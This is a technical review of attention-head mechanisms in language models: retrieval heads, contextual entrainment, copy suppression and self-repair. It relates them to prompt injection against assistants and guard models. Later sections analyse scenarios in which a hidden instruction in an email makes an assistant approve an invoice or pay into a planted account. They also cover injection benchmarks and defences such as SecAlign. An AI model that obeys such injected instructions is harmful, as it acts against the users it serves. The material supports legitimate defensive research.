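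### Fetching a passage that a question calls for

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied copying in response to a question. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked something that only this sentence could answer. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. For each head, they counted the needle tokens that received the head's strongest attention at the moment the model was generating them:

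$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ matched in this way. A score of 0.9 on a ten-token needle means the head attended to nine of the tokens as the model wrote each one. Wu and colleagues called a head a retrieval head if its average score over about 600 tests exceeded 0.1. They examined models from four families, and only 3 to 6 per cent of the heads in each model passed.

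Attention alone does not show what a head contributes, so Wu and colleagues also ran ablations. Switching off about 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while switching off random heads lowered scores much less. A model with some of its retrieval heads off might mention the sandwich but leave out the park, and with all of them off it wrote a fluent but wrong answer about the Golden Gate Bridge.

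Retrieval heads matter for injected text because they can select the wrong passage. Wu and colleagues found that in some failures these heads were active but attended to an irrelevant part of the text. If an email contained a false due date next to the real one, a question about the due date could lead these heads to either date. The injected text would only have to look like the requested information, without sharing any prefix with the answer.

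A guard built from an existing language model probably has retrieval heads too. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further for chat or longer contexts, and found that the heads' scores correlated at more than 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated model families. They did not test a guard, and guard training may change the model more than chat training does.

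In the same experiments, switching these heads off lowered one model's scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 per cent. It also harmed tasks in which the model reasoned in writing before it answered, because the model lost track of important parts of the input. It made little difference when the model answered the same kinds of question directly from its own knowledge. A reasoning guard that has to consult both an email and a policy does a similar job to the tasks that suffered, so it may also perform worse without these heads.

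Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that the set of active retrieval heads changes from one generated token to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met the retrieval condition at an average step, but 238 met it at some point. To test whether these momentary heads matter, they ran each step once to identify the retrieving heads, discarded the token, and ran the step again with those heads switched off. This did far more harm than switching off the same number of heads from a fixed list. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero as they switched off more of the momentary heads, up to 20 at a time, even though some heads from the fixed list became active in their place.

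The comparison somewhat favours the momentary heads, because Lin and colleagues selected them using the token that the model was about to produce. It still means that a developer who switches off a fixed list of retrieval heads would leave many others available. The list would also depend on how retrieval heads are defined. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a score based on strict copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases a passage or reasons about it.

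### How surrounding words help to copy a name

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* that when a question asks for a name in the context, the model's answer depends on the words around the name as well as on a head that attends to the name and copies it. They put 100 names of well-known people into five short prompts and gave them to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. One prompt, for example, said that the person was a friend and then asked for the friend's name.

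The researchers cut individual attention links by setting their weights to zero after the softmax, which left the other weights in the same attention operation unchanged. They stopped the surrounding tokens from attending to the name but still let the position that produced the answer attend to it. In almost half the cases, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". It had identified the person but lost the exact wording, much as Feucht and colleagues' models paraphrased without their token induction heads.

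In two of the five prompts, the model often gave a wrong name or no name. When asked to pick the person from a list that contained "mouse" and "Nobel", it answered "Mouse". In these two prompts, the answering position had also stopped attending strongly to the name. Restoring that attention brought back the correct person in almost every case, so the surrounding tokens apparently help direct later attention to the name.

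One explanation is that the surrounding tokens store a copy of the name for later use. To test this, He et al. let the answering position attend to the surrounding tokens but not to the name, and almost all the answers were wrong. A few were correct when the prompt added an accurate description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". The wrong profession did not help, nor did "a human", which is accurate but too general.

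He and colleagues also allowed access to single-token names only within a window of consecutive layers. Windows in the first half of the model produced no correct answers. Most of the copying came from layers around layer 20 and near the end, while the layers in between contributed less. The experiments cover one model and very short prompts, and an email would contain many more tokens that could help or interfere. Still, the results suggest that a defence that prevents other tokens from attending to an email may also prevent an assistant from quoting the sender's name correctly.

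### When a word only has to be present

All the forms of copying so far need something at the current position that points back to the earlier text. Contextual entrainment does not. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a token becomes more likely simply because it has appeared earlier. For a token $t$, a context $c$ and a question $q$, the size of the effect is the change in the token's logit when the context precedes the question:

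$$\Delta_t = z_t(c, q) - z_t(q)$$

They built their prompts from a collection of simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the colours of fruit, and used 15 types of relation. Suppose the question is what colour mangoes are on the inside. The correct answer in the collection is "orange". Before the question, the researchers put one of four kinds of context:

- A related context states a fact of the same type about something else, for example that bananas are white on the inside.
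- An irrelevant context states a fact of another type, for example that the capital of Canada is Ottawa.
- A random context is a single word drawn from a large collection of English text, such as "Promotion".
- A counterfactual context resembles a related one but is false, for example that bananas are green on the inside.

In each case they tracked the correct answer and the context word that could distract the model ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green"). The averages for Llama-3.1-8B across all relations were as follows.

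| Context | Distracting word's logit, without and with context | Correct answer's logit, without and with context |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 |
| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 |

The distracting word gained between 4 and 5 logits whether or not it was related to the question. A gain of 4 logits makes a token about 55 times as likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same. The average probability of the random words rose about tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.35 per cent. In Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, random words gained a similar 4.3 logits. Three other models also showed the effect, although random words gained only 1.4 logits in GPT-2 XL, the oldest of them.

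The random condition gives the best evidence that entrainment differs from induction, because a single word at the start of the prompt has no token before it that could recur in the question. Related contexts give weaker evidence. In the mango example, "are" comes before "white" in the context and also ends the question's prompt, so an ordinary induction head could promote "white" too.

The context's meaning still affects the strength of entrainment. False contexts made the distracting word more likely than true ones did. Related contexts also made the correct answer more likely, because they showed what kind of answer was wanted. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, it favoured "love" and "football" if given no context, but "Spanish" if the prompt began with a sentence about Russian in Russia.

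This trigger is almost impossible to avoid with an email, since every word of the email is in the context. But Niu and colleagues' contexts were a sentence or less and came directly before the question, so they give little indication of how strong the effect would be for one word among thousands. A probability of 0.35 per cent seldom decides an answer, though a gain of 4 logits could matter much more when a guard gives two verdict words nearly equal probability.

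### The search for entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Testing heads one at a time would miss combinations, so they gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads a switch and let training find which ones to turn off together. In outline, training minimised

$$z_{\text{distractor}} - z_{\text{correct}} + \lambda \times (\text{share of heads switched off})$$

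where $\lambda$ sets the cost of removing more heads. A switch that is either on or off gives training no gradient to follow, so the method treats it as a random choice with a smoothly adjustable probability. The researchers ran a separate search for each relation, using 80 per cent of its facts for training and 10 per cent for the final test.

For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5 per cent of the total.

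| Measure | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Correct answer's lead | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's average rank | 1,757 | 37.5 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With all heads on, the context cut the correct answer's lead over the distractor from 10.76 to 7.69 logits. The distractor rose from roughly the 1,757th most likely token to about the 38th, but the correct answer stayed first every time. A lead of 7.69 logits still makes the correct answer more than 2,000 times as likely as the distractor. With the 36 heads off, the context raised the distractor's logit by only 0.14, compared with 4.24 when they were on. The lead grew to 13.20 logits, higher than without any context, because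 the related sentence still helped the correct answer.

Exact-match induction probably does not explain this result. In Niu and colleagues' example, the context gives Moscow as Germany's capital, and "Moscow" comes right after "is". The question about Nigeria ends in "the city of", so an induction head that matched the final "of" would promote "Germany", which followed "of" in the context, rather than "Moscow".

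Other abilities declined little by the measure that Niu and colleagues preferred, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's three most likely tokens. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 100 per cent, and accuracy at correcting misspelt words after one example fell from 73.6 to 72.0 per cent. When only the most likely token counted, accuracy fell from 72.0 to 54.5 per cent on naming the country of a landmark, and rose from 37.0 to 60.3 per cent on naming a country's language. Niu and colleagues consider this stricter measure unstable because many questions have several acceptable answers. However, a guard often acts on its single most likely verdict, so its developer would need to take such changes into account.

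The search also selected different sets of heads on different runs. Five further runs for capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads each, and any two runs shared between 32 and 55 per cent of the heads that either had chosen. This overlap is far above the 3 to 5 per cent expected by chance, but many alternative sets could still exist. Niu and colleagues suggest that the heads may belong to a larger circuit or that other components can take over their function.

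### Model size and whole sentences

In the Cerebras-GPT family, larger models were less affected by false statements in the context but more affected by random words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that the effect followed a power law, $E(N) = a N^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $b$ was −0.33 for counterfactual contexts and +0.22 for random words, so each doubling in size reduced the effect of a false statement by about 20 per cent and increased the effect of a random word by about 16 per cent. From the smallest model to the largest, the gain from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, and the gain from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

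A second model family, Pythia, showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models become better both at reproducing patterns from the context and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they learned in training. A random word contains no statement to reject, so only the first ability applies. Kukreja and colleagues did not look inside the models to test this explanation, and both model families are old.

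Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied 26 newer models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured how much more likely a model is to repeat a whole sentence $c$ of $n$ tokens when that sentence precedes the question:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

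Here $c_{<i}$ stands for the sentence's tokens that the model has already repeated. In the Qwen3 family, the effect weakened from 3.91 in the smallest model, where the average token became about 50 times as likely, to 3.35 in the largest, where it became about 28 times as likely. For false statements, however, the effect grew slightly with model size.

Liu and Chu's result seems to contradict that of Kukreja and colleagues, but the two studies used different measures. Kukreja and colleagues scored one word directly after the question, while Liu and Chu scored every token of the sentence, each given the ones before it. Ordinary induction can add to the effect from the second token on, so the sentence-level effect is probably a mixture of entrainment and induction.

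Context also changed the answers that models generated freely. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4 per cent of Liu and Chu's factual questions correctly with no added statement, 44.7 per cent after a true statement about something else, and 22.4 per cent after a false statement about the subject of the question. Accuracy fell much less in the version trained to follow instructions, which scored 79.2, 73.0 and 55.3 per cent in the same three conditions. The drop after false statements doesn't come only from copying, since a model may reasonably treat a statement in its prompt as information to use.

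Sentences that shared the context's general subject but did not appear in it also gained more probability in large models than in small ones. Liu and Chu conclude that large models respond less to the exact words of the context and more to its topic and style.

Context can influence an answer without any copying head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which respond when the prompt contains a cue that names a particular answer. These heads look like candidates for induction heads, so the paper applies both standard tests. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed as induction heads, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them. On the copying test, all ten scored no better than a head that does not copy.

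### One set of heads or many

Niu and colleagues leaned towards the view that each type of question has its own entrainment heads. If so, a developer would need to run a separate search for everything a guard might read. Their searches selected between 30 and 110 heads, depending on the relation. On questions about a country's largest city, the heads selected for capitals worked almost as well as those selected for that relation, raising the correct answer's lead from 8.68 to 13.27 logits. On questions about company headquarters, the capitals heads raised the lead only from 3.94 to 6.81, compared with 14.68 for the heads selected for headquarters.

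Liu and Chu found a more general set of heads by running a search for each of 16 relations and keeping the heads that at least half of the searches selected. These shared heads were 2 to 4 per cent of the total in each of six models. Switching them off roughly halved sentence-level entrainment, from 2.02 to 1.11 on average. Switching off the dedicated heads nearly eliminated it, reducing it to 0.05, but lowered accuracy on questions without context by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads. Switching off the same number of random heads left entrainment unchanged and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

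Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, addressed the disagreement directly with 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts put a true fact before a parallel question, for example that the capital of Japan is Tokyo before a question about the capital of China. Let $M$ be the correct answer's lead over the distractor. They measured how much of the lost lead a set of heads $S$ restores when switched off:

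$$R_S = \frac{M_S(\text{with context}) - M(\text{with context})}{M(\text{without context}) - M(\text{with context})}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery. The 80 heads found by a general search across all relations reached 1.464 on average, slightly more than the 1.404 reached by 80 heads found by searching only the relation being tested. Single-relation searches had also found 75 of the 80 general heads at least once. Heads that single-relation searches rarely selected reached only 0.082. The general set harmed the model's answers to ordinary factual questions less than the single-relation sets did, perhaps because a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to answer questions about that relation.

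Heads from one relation still worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones, and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi therefore describe a mixture of a shared core and smaller parts that depend on the type of relation.

Their account fits the evidence better than a separate circuit for each relation. When Niu and colleagues repeated their search on the same relation, the results disagreed on about half of the heads, so finding different heads for different relations is weak evidence of different mechanisms. However, the context and the question in Zheng and Shi's prompts use the same sentence pattern. The words directly before "Tokyo" recur directly before the answer, so some of their shared heads may be induction heads. All three searches also used short factual questions, and the heads that several factual relations share may not be the ones that affect a guard's verdict.

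### Which triggers an email can meet

The last column of the table applies each trigger to the example of an assistant that summarizes an email containing a hidden instruction. None of these experiments used such an email.

| Mechanism | Trigger | What the model copies | Would injected text in an email meet the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | One or more tokens from earlier in the context recur at the current position | The exact token that followed them | Only after the summary has repeated part of the text, for example the start of a planted link |
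| Concept induction heads | The model is repeating, translating or rewording an earlier passage | The meaning of a whole word, possibly in another language | Yes, if the summary covers the passage that contains the injected text |
| Retrieval heads | A question or task calls for information from the context | Tokens from the passage that seems to answer it | Yes, if the injected text looks like the information the user wants |
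| Exact copying of a name | A question asks for a name, and surrounding tokens have attended to it | The name in its original form | Yes, for a name in the injected text that the user's request calls for |
| Contextual entrainment | The token has appeared in the context | No passage, only a higher probability for that token | Yes, for every word, but the effect is usually too small to change a confident answer |

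## Copy suppression and other counterweights to repetition

Some attention heads find a word in the context and make it less likely. Olsson and colleagues saw a few of these in their larger models, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one in detail in GPT-2 Small. That head mainly lowers the logit of a word that the model is already likely to repeat. Whether a word from an email reaches a summary therefore depends on suppression as well as copying. Suppression also complicates experiments on copying heads, because it weakens when there is less copying to oppose.

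### How copy suppression works

After the words "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love", which is already in the context. A head in a later layer responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the logit for that word, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

This head differs from an induction head in what it searches for. At "and", an induction head looks for a place where "and" occurred before. A copy suppression head looks for the word that the residual stream currently favours as the next one. Let $u(t)$ be the vector in $W_U$ that yields the logit of token $t$, written as a row, and let $\tilde e(s)$ be the model's vector for a context token $s$ after the first feed-forward block. If the model leans toward $t$, the head's match score includes the term

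$$u(t)\,W_{QK}\,\tilde e(s)^{\top}$$

In a copy suppression head, this term is highest when $s$ and $t$ are the same token. Full attention to $s$ then changes the logit of $s$ by

$$\tilde e(s)\,W_{OV}\,u(s)^{\top}$$

which is negative.

The same thing happens in ordinary web text. In one passage that mentioned Beijing and later read "A university in", the model favored "Beijing" as the next word, but the actual word was "Northeastern". The head improved the prediction by lowering the probability of "Beijing". Because the head responds to words the model is already favoring, it may not suppress a word whose probability has risen only slightly through contextual entrainment.

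### One head in GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, both counted from zero. They first worked out the head's behaviour from its weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token's own logit was among the ten it lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". To test what the head attends to, they gave it a query that represented a tendency to predict one token and compared the query with every token in the vocabulary. The best match was the token itself in 95.7 per cent of cases.

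These calculations assume that each vector holds information about only one token, which is rarely true in a running model. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78 per cent of the time.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own logit. Averages replaced the rest. They then compared the result with complete removal of the head's direct effect on the logits:

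$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's output, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. The share was 76.9 per cent.

That figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained 82 per cent of the head's average effect on prediction error, but only 45 per cent of the absolute change in error on each token. In a stricter test, the head could base its attention only on how strongly the model favoured predicting each token in the context. This preserved 25 per cent of the effect, or 61 per cent with related words included and a correction fitted for each token. Copy suppression is therefore well supported as the head's main function, but it does not fully describe the head's behaviour.

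Suppression also spreads to related words. After "prisons", for example, the head suppressed "prison" most. McDougall and colleagues do not know why such heads form. These heads may correct overconfidence, since removing L10H7's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The head worsened predictions on individual tokens almost as often as it improved them.

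L10H7 also scored highest of the model's heads for opposing induction on repeated random tokens, so the same head can counter more than one form of copying. Using the attention test, the researchers found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium. They also found weaker examples in Pythia models.

### Words that a prompt plants or forbids

The experiments closest to text injection put a false statement in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what determines whether GPT-2 Small outputs the false word from the prompt or the true word it learned in training. L10H7 and a second head, L11H10, accounted for almost 70 per cent of the head contributions that favoured the true word. Both attended to the false word and lowered its logit, and neither did much to raise the logit of the true one. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025),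 confirmed that the true word prevails because these heads suppress the false one.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that the heads suppress copying in general rather than recognising falsehood, and would also lower the logit of a true word that appeared in the prompt. The weight analysis of L10H7 supports this reading, because the head lowers the logit of almost any token the model is about to repeat, and neither formula above includes a term for truth. In the email example, such a head would suppress the sender's real invoice number as readily as a planted one.

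An instruction can also trigger suppression. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) examines attention heads in Llama-2 chat models that make a word less likely when the prompt forbids it. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the strongest of these heads gave the forbidden word 40 per cent of its attention on average, and the next strongest gave it only 1 per cent, so the heads probably do not all work in the same way.

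### Self-repair

Removing a copying head often changes the output less than the head's own contribution would suggest, because later components compensate for the missing head. This effect is called self-repair. McDougall and colleagues studied it with unfinished sentences. In one example, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the missing last word is "John". Three heads in GPT-2 Small do most of the copying of "John" to the output. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, respond by lowering "John", though not enough to change the answer. When the copying heads are removed, these two heads have less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss.

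The following numbers are invented. They give each component's contribution to the lead of "John" over "Mary", in logits.

| Component | Copying head on | Copying head off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Suppression head | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Backup head | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Total | +2.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 |

The copying head contributed 3 logits, multiplying the odds of "John" over "Mary" by about 20. Removing it reduces the logit difference by only 1.7, which divides the odds by about 5.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution, here −1.7 − (−3.0) = 1.3 logits. Weaker suppression accounts for 0.5 logits of this, or 38 per cent.

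In the real experiment, the two suppression heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend less to a name while the main heads are copying it and more once those heads are gone. Removing one head at a time can easily miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each one alone, and a known backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time. When the heads are ranked by how much more important each becomes after the main copying heads are removed, the figure is 94 per cent.

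Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in ordinary text across several model families. It occurred when they removed many of the later heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from rescaling, without any other head or feed-forward block. A model rescales the final vector to a standard size before calculating the logits. Removing a head tends to shrink that vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

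They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one: the later components oppose the copying head all the time, and an ablation only releases that opposition. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal from the copying heads, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one, and found that a later component's contribution follows roughly a straight line:

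$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ marks a counterweight. On the naming task, seven of the ten later heads tested fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next head. Removing the signal therefore raised L10H7's contribution by about 0.89 logits. On this account, part of the noise arises because a standard ablation removes a different amount of signal from each prompt.

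The evidence for persistent opposition is stronger than the evidence that it follows an exact straight line. In a related experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether a statement was true or false, and a curve predicted the held-out measurements more accurately than a straight line. One or two feed-forward neurons carried more than half of each model's verdict. Of the 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 52 worked against them and 16 reinforced them. A one-word verdict can therefore have its own counterweights, although these opposed the model's judgement rather than a word copied from the statement.

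Suppression may contribute less in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) divides self-repair into weaker suppression, changes in other components and rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from weaker suppression. In the Pythia family, suppression heads normally took about 1.1 logits off the correct name's lead in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. After the removal of heads that contributed 0.5 logits, the smaller model recovered slightly more than the full loss, while the larger one still lost 0.38 logits.

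The decline was uneven, however. In a second test with new prompts, weaker suppression restored 0.58 logits at 410 million parameters but almost nothing at 1 and 1.4 billion, where other attention heads compensated instead. Even so, a copying head that looks dispensable in a small model may be needed in a larger one.

### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used the same naming task to track the two processes through training. They tested checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and of another 160-million-parameter model with more frequent checkpoints. For each sentence, they checked whether the correct name had a higher logit than the name that appears twice, which random guessing would get right half the time.

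Early in training, all three models fell well below chance, to between 29 and 36 per cent. The low point came at step 1,000 or 2,000 of 143,000, and accuracy later rose almost to 100 per cent. Nine further training runs of the smallest model, with different random seeds, data order or starting weights, had an average low of 27.7 per cent. Meanwhile, the 160-million-parameter model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text. At its low point it rarely ranked either name first, so "below chance" describes only its preference between the two.

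To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each head in turn and selected the heads whose replacement helped the correct name. This gave 21, 17 and 22 heads in the three models, from smallest to largest. Then, using new names and sentences, they replaced the outputs of all the selected heads at once with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. The correct name gained 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 logits relative to the repeated one.

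This showed that the heads did harm, but not that they copied a name. To test for copying, the researchers replaced only the information that the heads received from the repeated name's first mention with information from a different name. In the smallest model, the original name's logit fell by about 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by about 2.3, so the heads were copying the name itself.

To identify the suppressing head, they selected the single head in each finished model whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name, then examined the same head at the low point. They also copied its finished weights into the early model without changing anything else.

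| | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second mention, low point → end of training | 0.9% → 93.4% | 6.2% → 33.6% | 1.4% → 52.7% |
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy at the low point with the finished head | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Share of the improvement in logits that this recovers | 35% | 68% | 41% |

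Copying the finished weights of eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered at most 11 per cent. In the two smaller models, the researchers also multiplied the early head's own output by up to 16, and accuracy stayed below chance. The head had not yet learned what to attend to and what to write. The head isn't the only source of the later success, because the finished models still scored 78 to 99 per cent when the researchers replaced its output with an average.

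In the model with frequent checkpoints, copying was measurably harmful by step 1,800, but a larger set of suppressing heads did not measurably help until step 6,000. Two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford followed a similar order with different heads. Dahiya and Blondin cannot say why copying comes first, though suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct.

Their suppressing heads are not necessarily copy suppression heads in McDougall and colleagues' sense. They lower the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, whereas L10H7 lowers the score of the correct one. Gupta and colleagues did apply McDougall and colleagues' weight tests to checkpoints of four Pythia models. Copy suppression broadly rose and fell with how much the middle layers overstated the correct name's lead. This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct excessive copying, but the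 evidence is correlational because they did not intervene during training.

### Premise 1 and the balance between heads

Premise 1 still holds, but language models also have circuits that lower the probability of text in their context, and the balance between copying and suppression varies with the context and the stage of training. The effect of a single set of heads can even reverse during training. In the released 160-million-parameter model, the copying heads that were harmful at the low point later helped the model predict the correct name. A list of a model's copying heads is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will repeat a particular passage.

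None of these studies tested suppression heads on a prompt injection or inside a guard model. Ortu and colleagues planted false statements in their prompts, but those statements contained no instructions. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false verdicts without trying to mislead the model.

For a guard, the direction of the effect is uncertain. Suppose a generative guard reads the email about product safety, and its earlier layers lean toward the verdict "safe". A copy suppression head could then attend to "safe" in the email and lower that token's logit, which would push the verdict toward "unsafe".

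## Repeating an instruction and obeying it

Premise 2, that copying circuits carry injected text into outputs, is easy to accept if it means only that an outsider's words may appear in a summary. For security, it matters more whether these circuits also make the assistant follow the outsider's instructions. Most of the evidence suggests that other parts of the model are responsible for that, but it is indirect.

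### Four responses to a hidden sentence

Suppose again that an email about an invoice contains a hidden instruction. The assistant could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | Repeats injected text? | Obeys the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| It warns the user that the email contains a suspicious instruction, and quotes it | Yes | No |
| It tells a colleague, in its own words, that the invoice is approved, because the hidden sentence said to | No | Yes |
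| It ends the summary with a word that the hidden sentence told it to print | Yes | Yes |
| It pays money into an account whose number appears in the hidden sentence | Yes, the number | Yes |

The hardest case to interpret is when an injected instruction asks the assistant to print a word and that word appears in the output. A copying head could have promoted the word, or the assistant could have followed the instruction, and counting the word's appearances alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

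To make the payment, the assistant has to start a transaction that the user did not ask for and then write the account number digit by digit. As with the planted link, induction heads are suited to copying the number but not to starting the payment, so without them the assistant might still start the payment and then enter the wrong number. Literal copying can therefore be necessary for a harmful action without causing the assistant to attempt it. This is an inference from how the circuits work, not an experimental result.

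The inference does not cover every fraud. If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice and the outsider has planted a false account number, the assistant obeys the user and errs only by selecting and copying the wrong number.

### Models that repeat more and obey less

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that measures repetition and obedience separately. Each of its 1,168 examples pairs a task with a text that has a short question inserted into it. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a passage, and the inserted question is which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California". A model that treats the question as part of the passage adds Stanford to its list, and a model that ignores it does neither. In translation tasks the model should translate the question with the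 rest of the text, and in editing tasks it should leave the question in the document.

A model can also both repeat an instruction and obey it, for instance by translating a question and then answering it. On editing tasks, 20.9 per cent of outputs both kept the question and answered it. Models obeyed most often in tasks that required them to reproduce the whole text. Across 48 combinations of models, reasoning settings and defences, they answered the question in 37.2 per cent of editing tasks and 23.7 per cent of translations, compared with 17.4 per cent of counting tasks and 10.7 per cent of listing tasks. Hermon and colleagues suggest that a model cannot drop a suspicious sentence from an edited or translated text without losing content, so it processes the sentence and often acts on it. This is some evidence for a link between copying and obeying, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

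Training can break the link between repeating an instruction and obeying it. The SecAlign defence trains a model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over those that follow an injected one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, with SecAlign, and with another defence, DefensiveTokens. The columns overlap because one output can both answer the question and treat it as text.

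| Version of the model | Obeyed the question | Treated it as text | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |

Both defences almost eliminated obedience, but only SecAlign made the model treat the question as text more often. Hermon and colleagues then trained the SecAlign model further to prefer treating the question as text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. They tested it on editing tasks, which they had left out of this training. The share of documents in which the model kept the question rose from 43.2 to 80.6 per cent, while obedience fell from 1.1 to 0.7 per cent.

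A model can therefore reproduce far more injected text without obeying it more often. The inserted questions were harmless and the researchers did not adapt them to the defences, so the exact rates may differ for determined attackers. The results also cover only behaviour, so they do not identify the attention heads involved.

### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

An injected instruction describes a task, so a model may obey it through heads that represent tasks rather than through copying heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

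To find function-vector heads, they used prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They recorded each head's average output on these prompts. They then shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the recorded output of one head at a time. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

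$$\text{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples, output of } h \text{ inserted}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples})$$

A high-scoring head carries task information that the shuffled prompt lacks. It does not need to attend to an earlier copy of the answer, because its recorded output is an average over many different prompts.

The two kinds of head are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vectors, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Switching off a model's best induction heads therefore also removes some of its ability to represent tasks.

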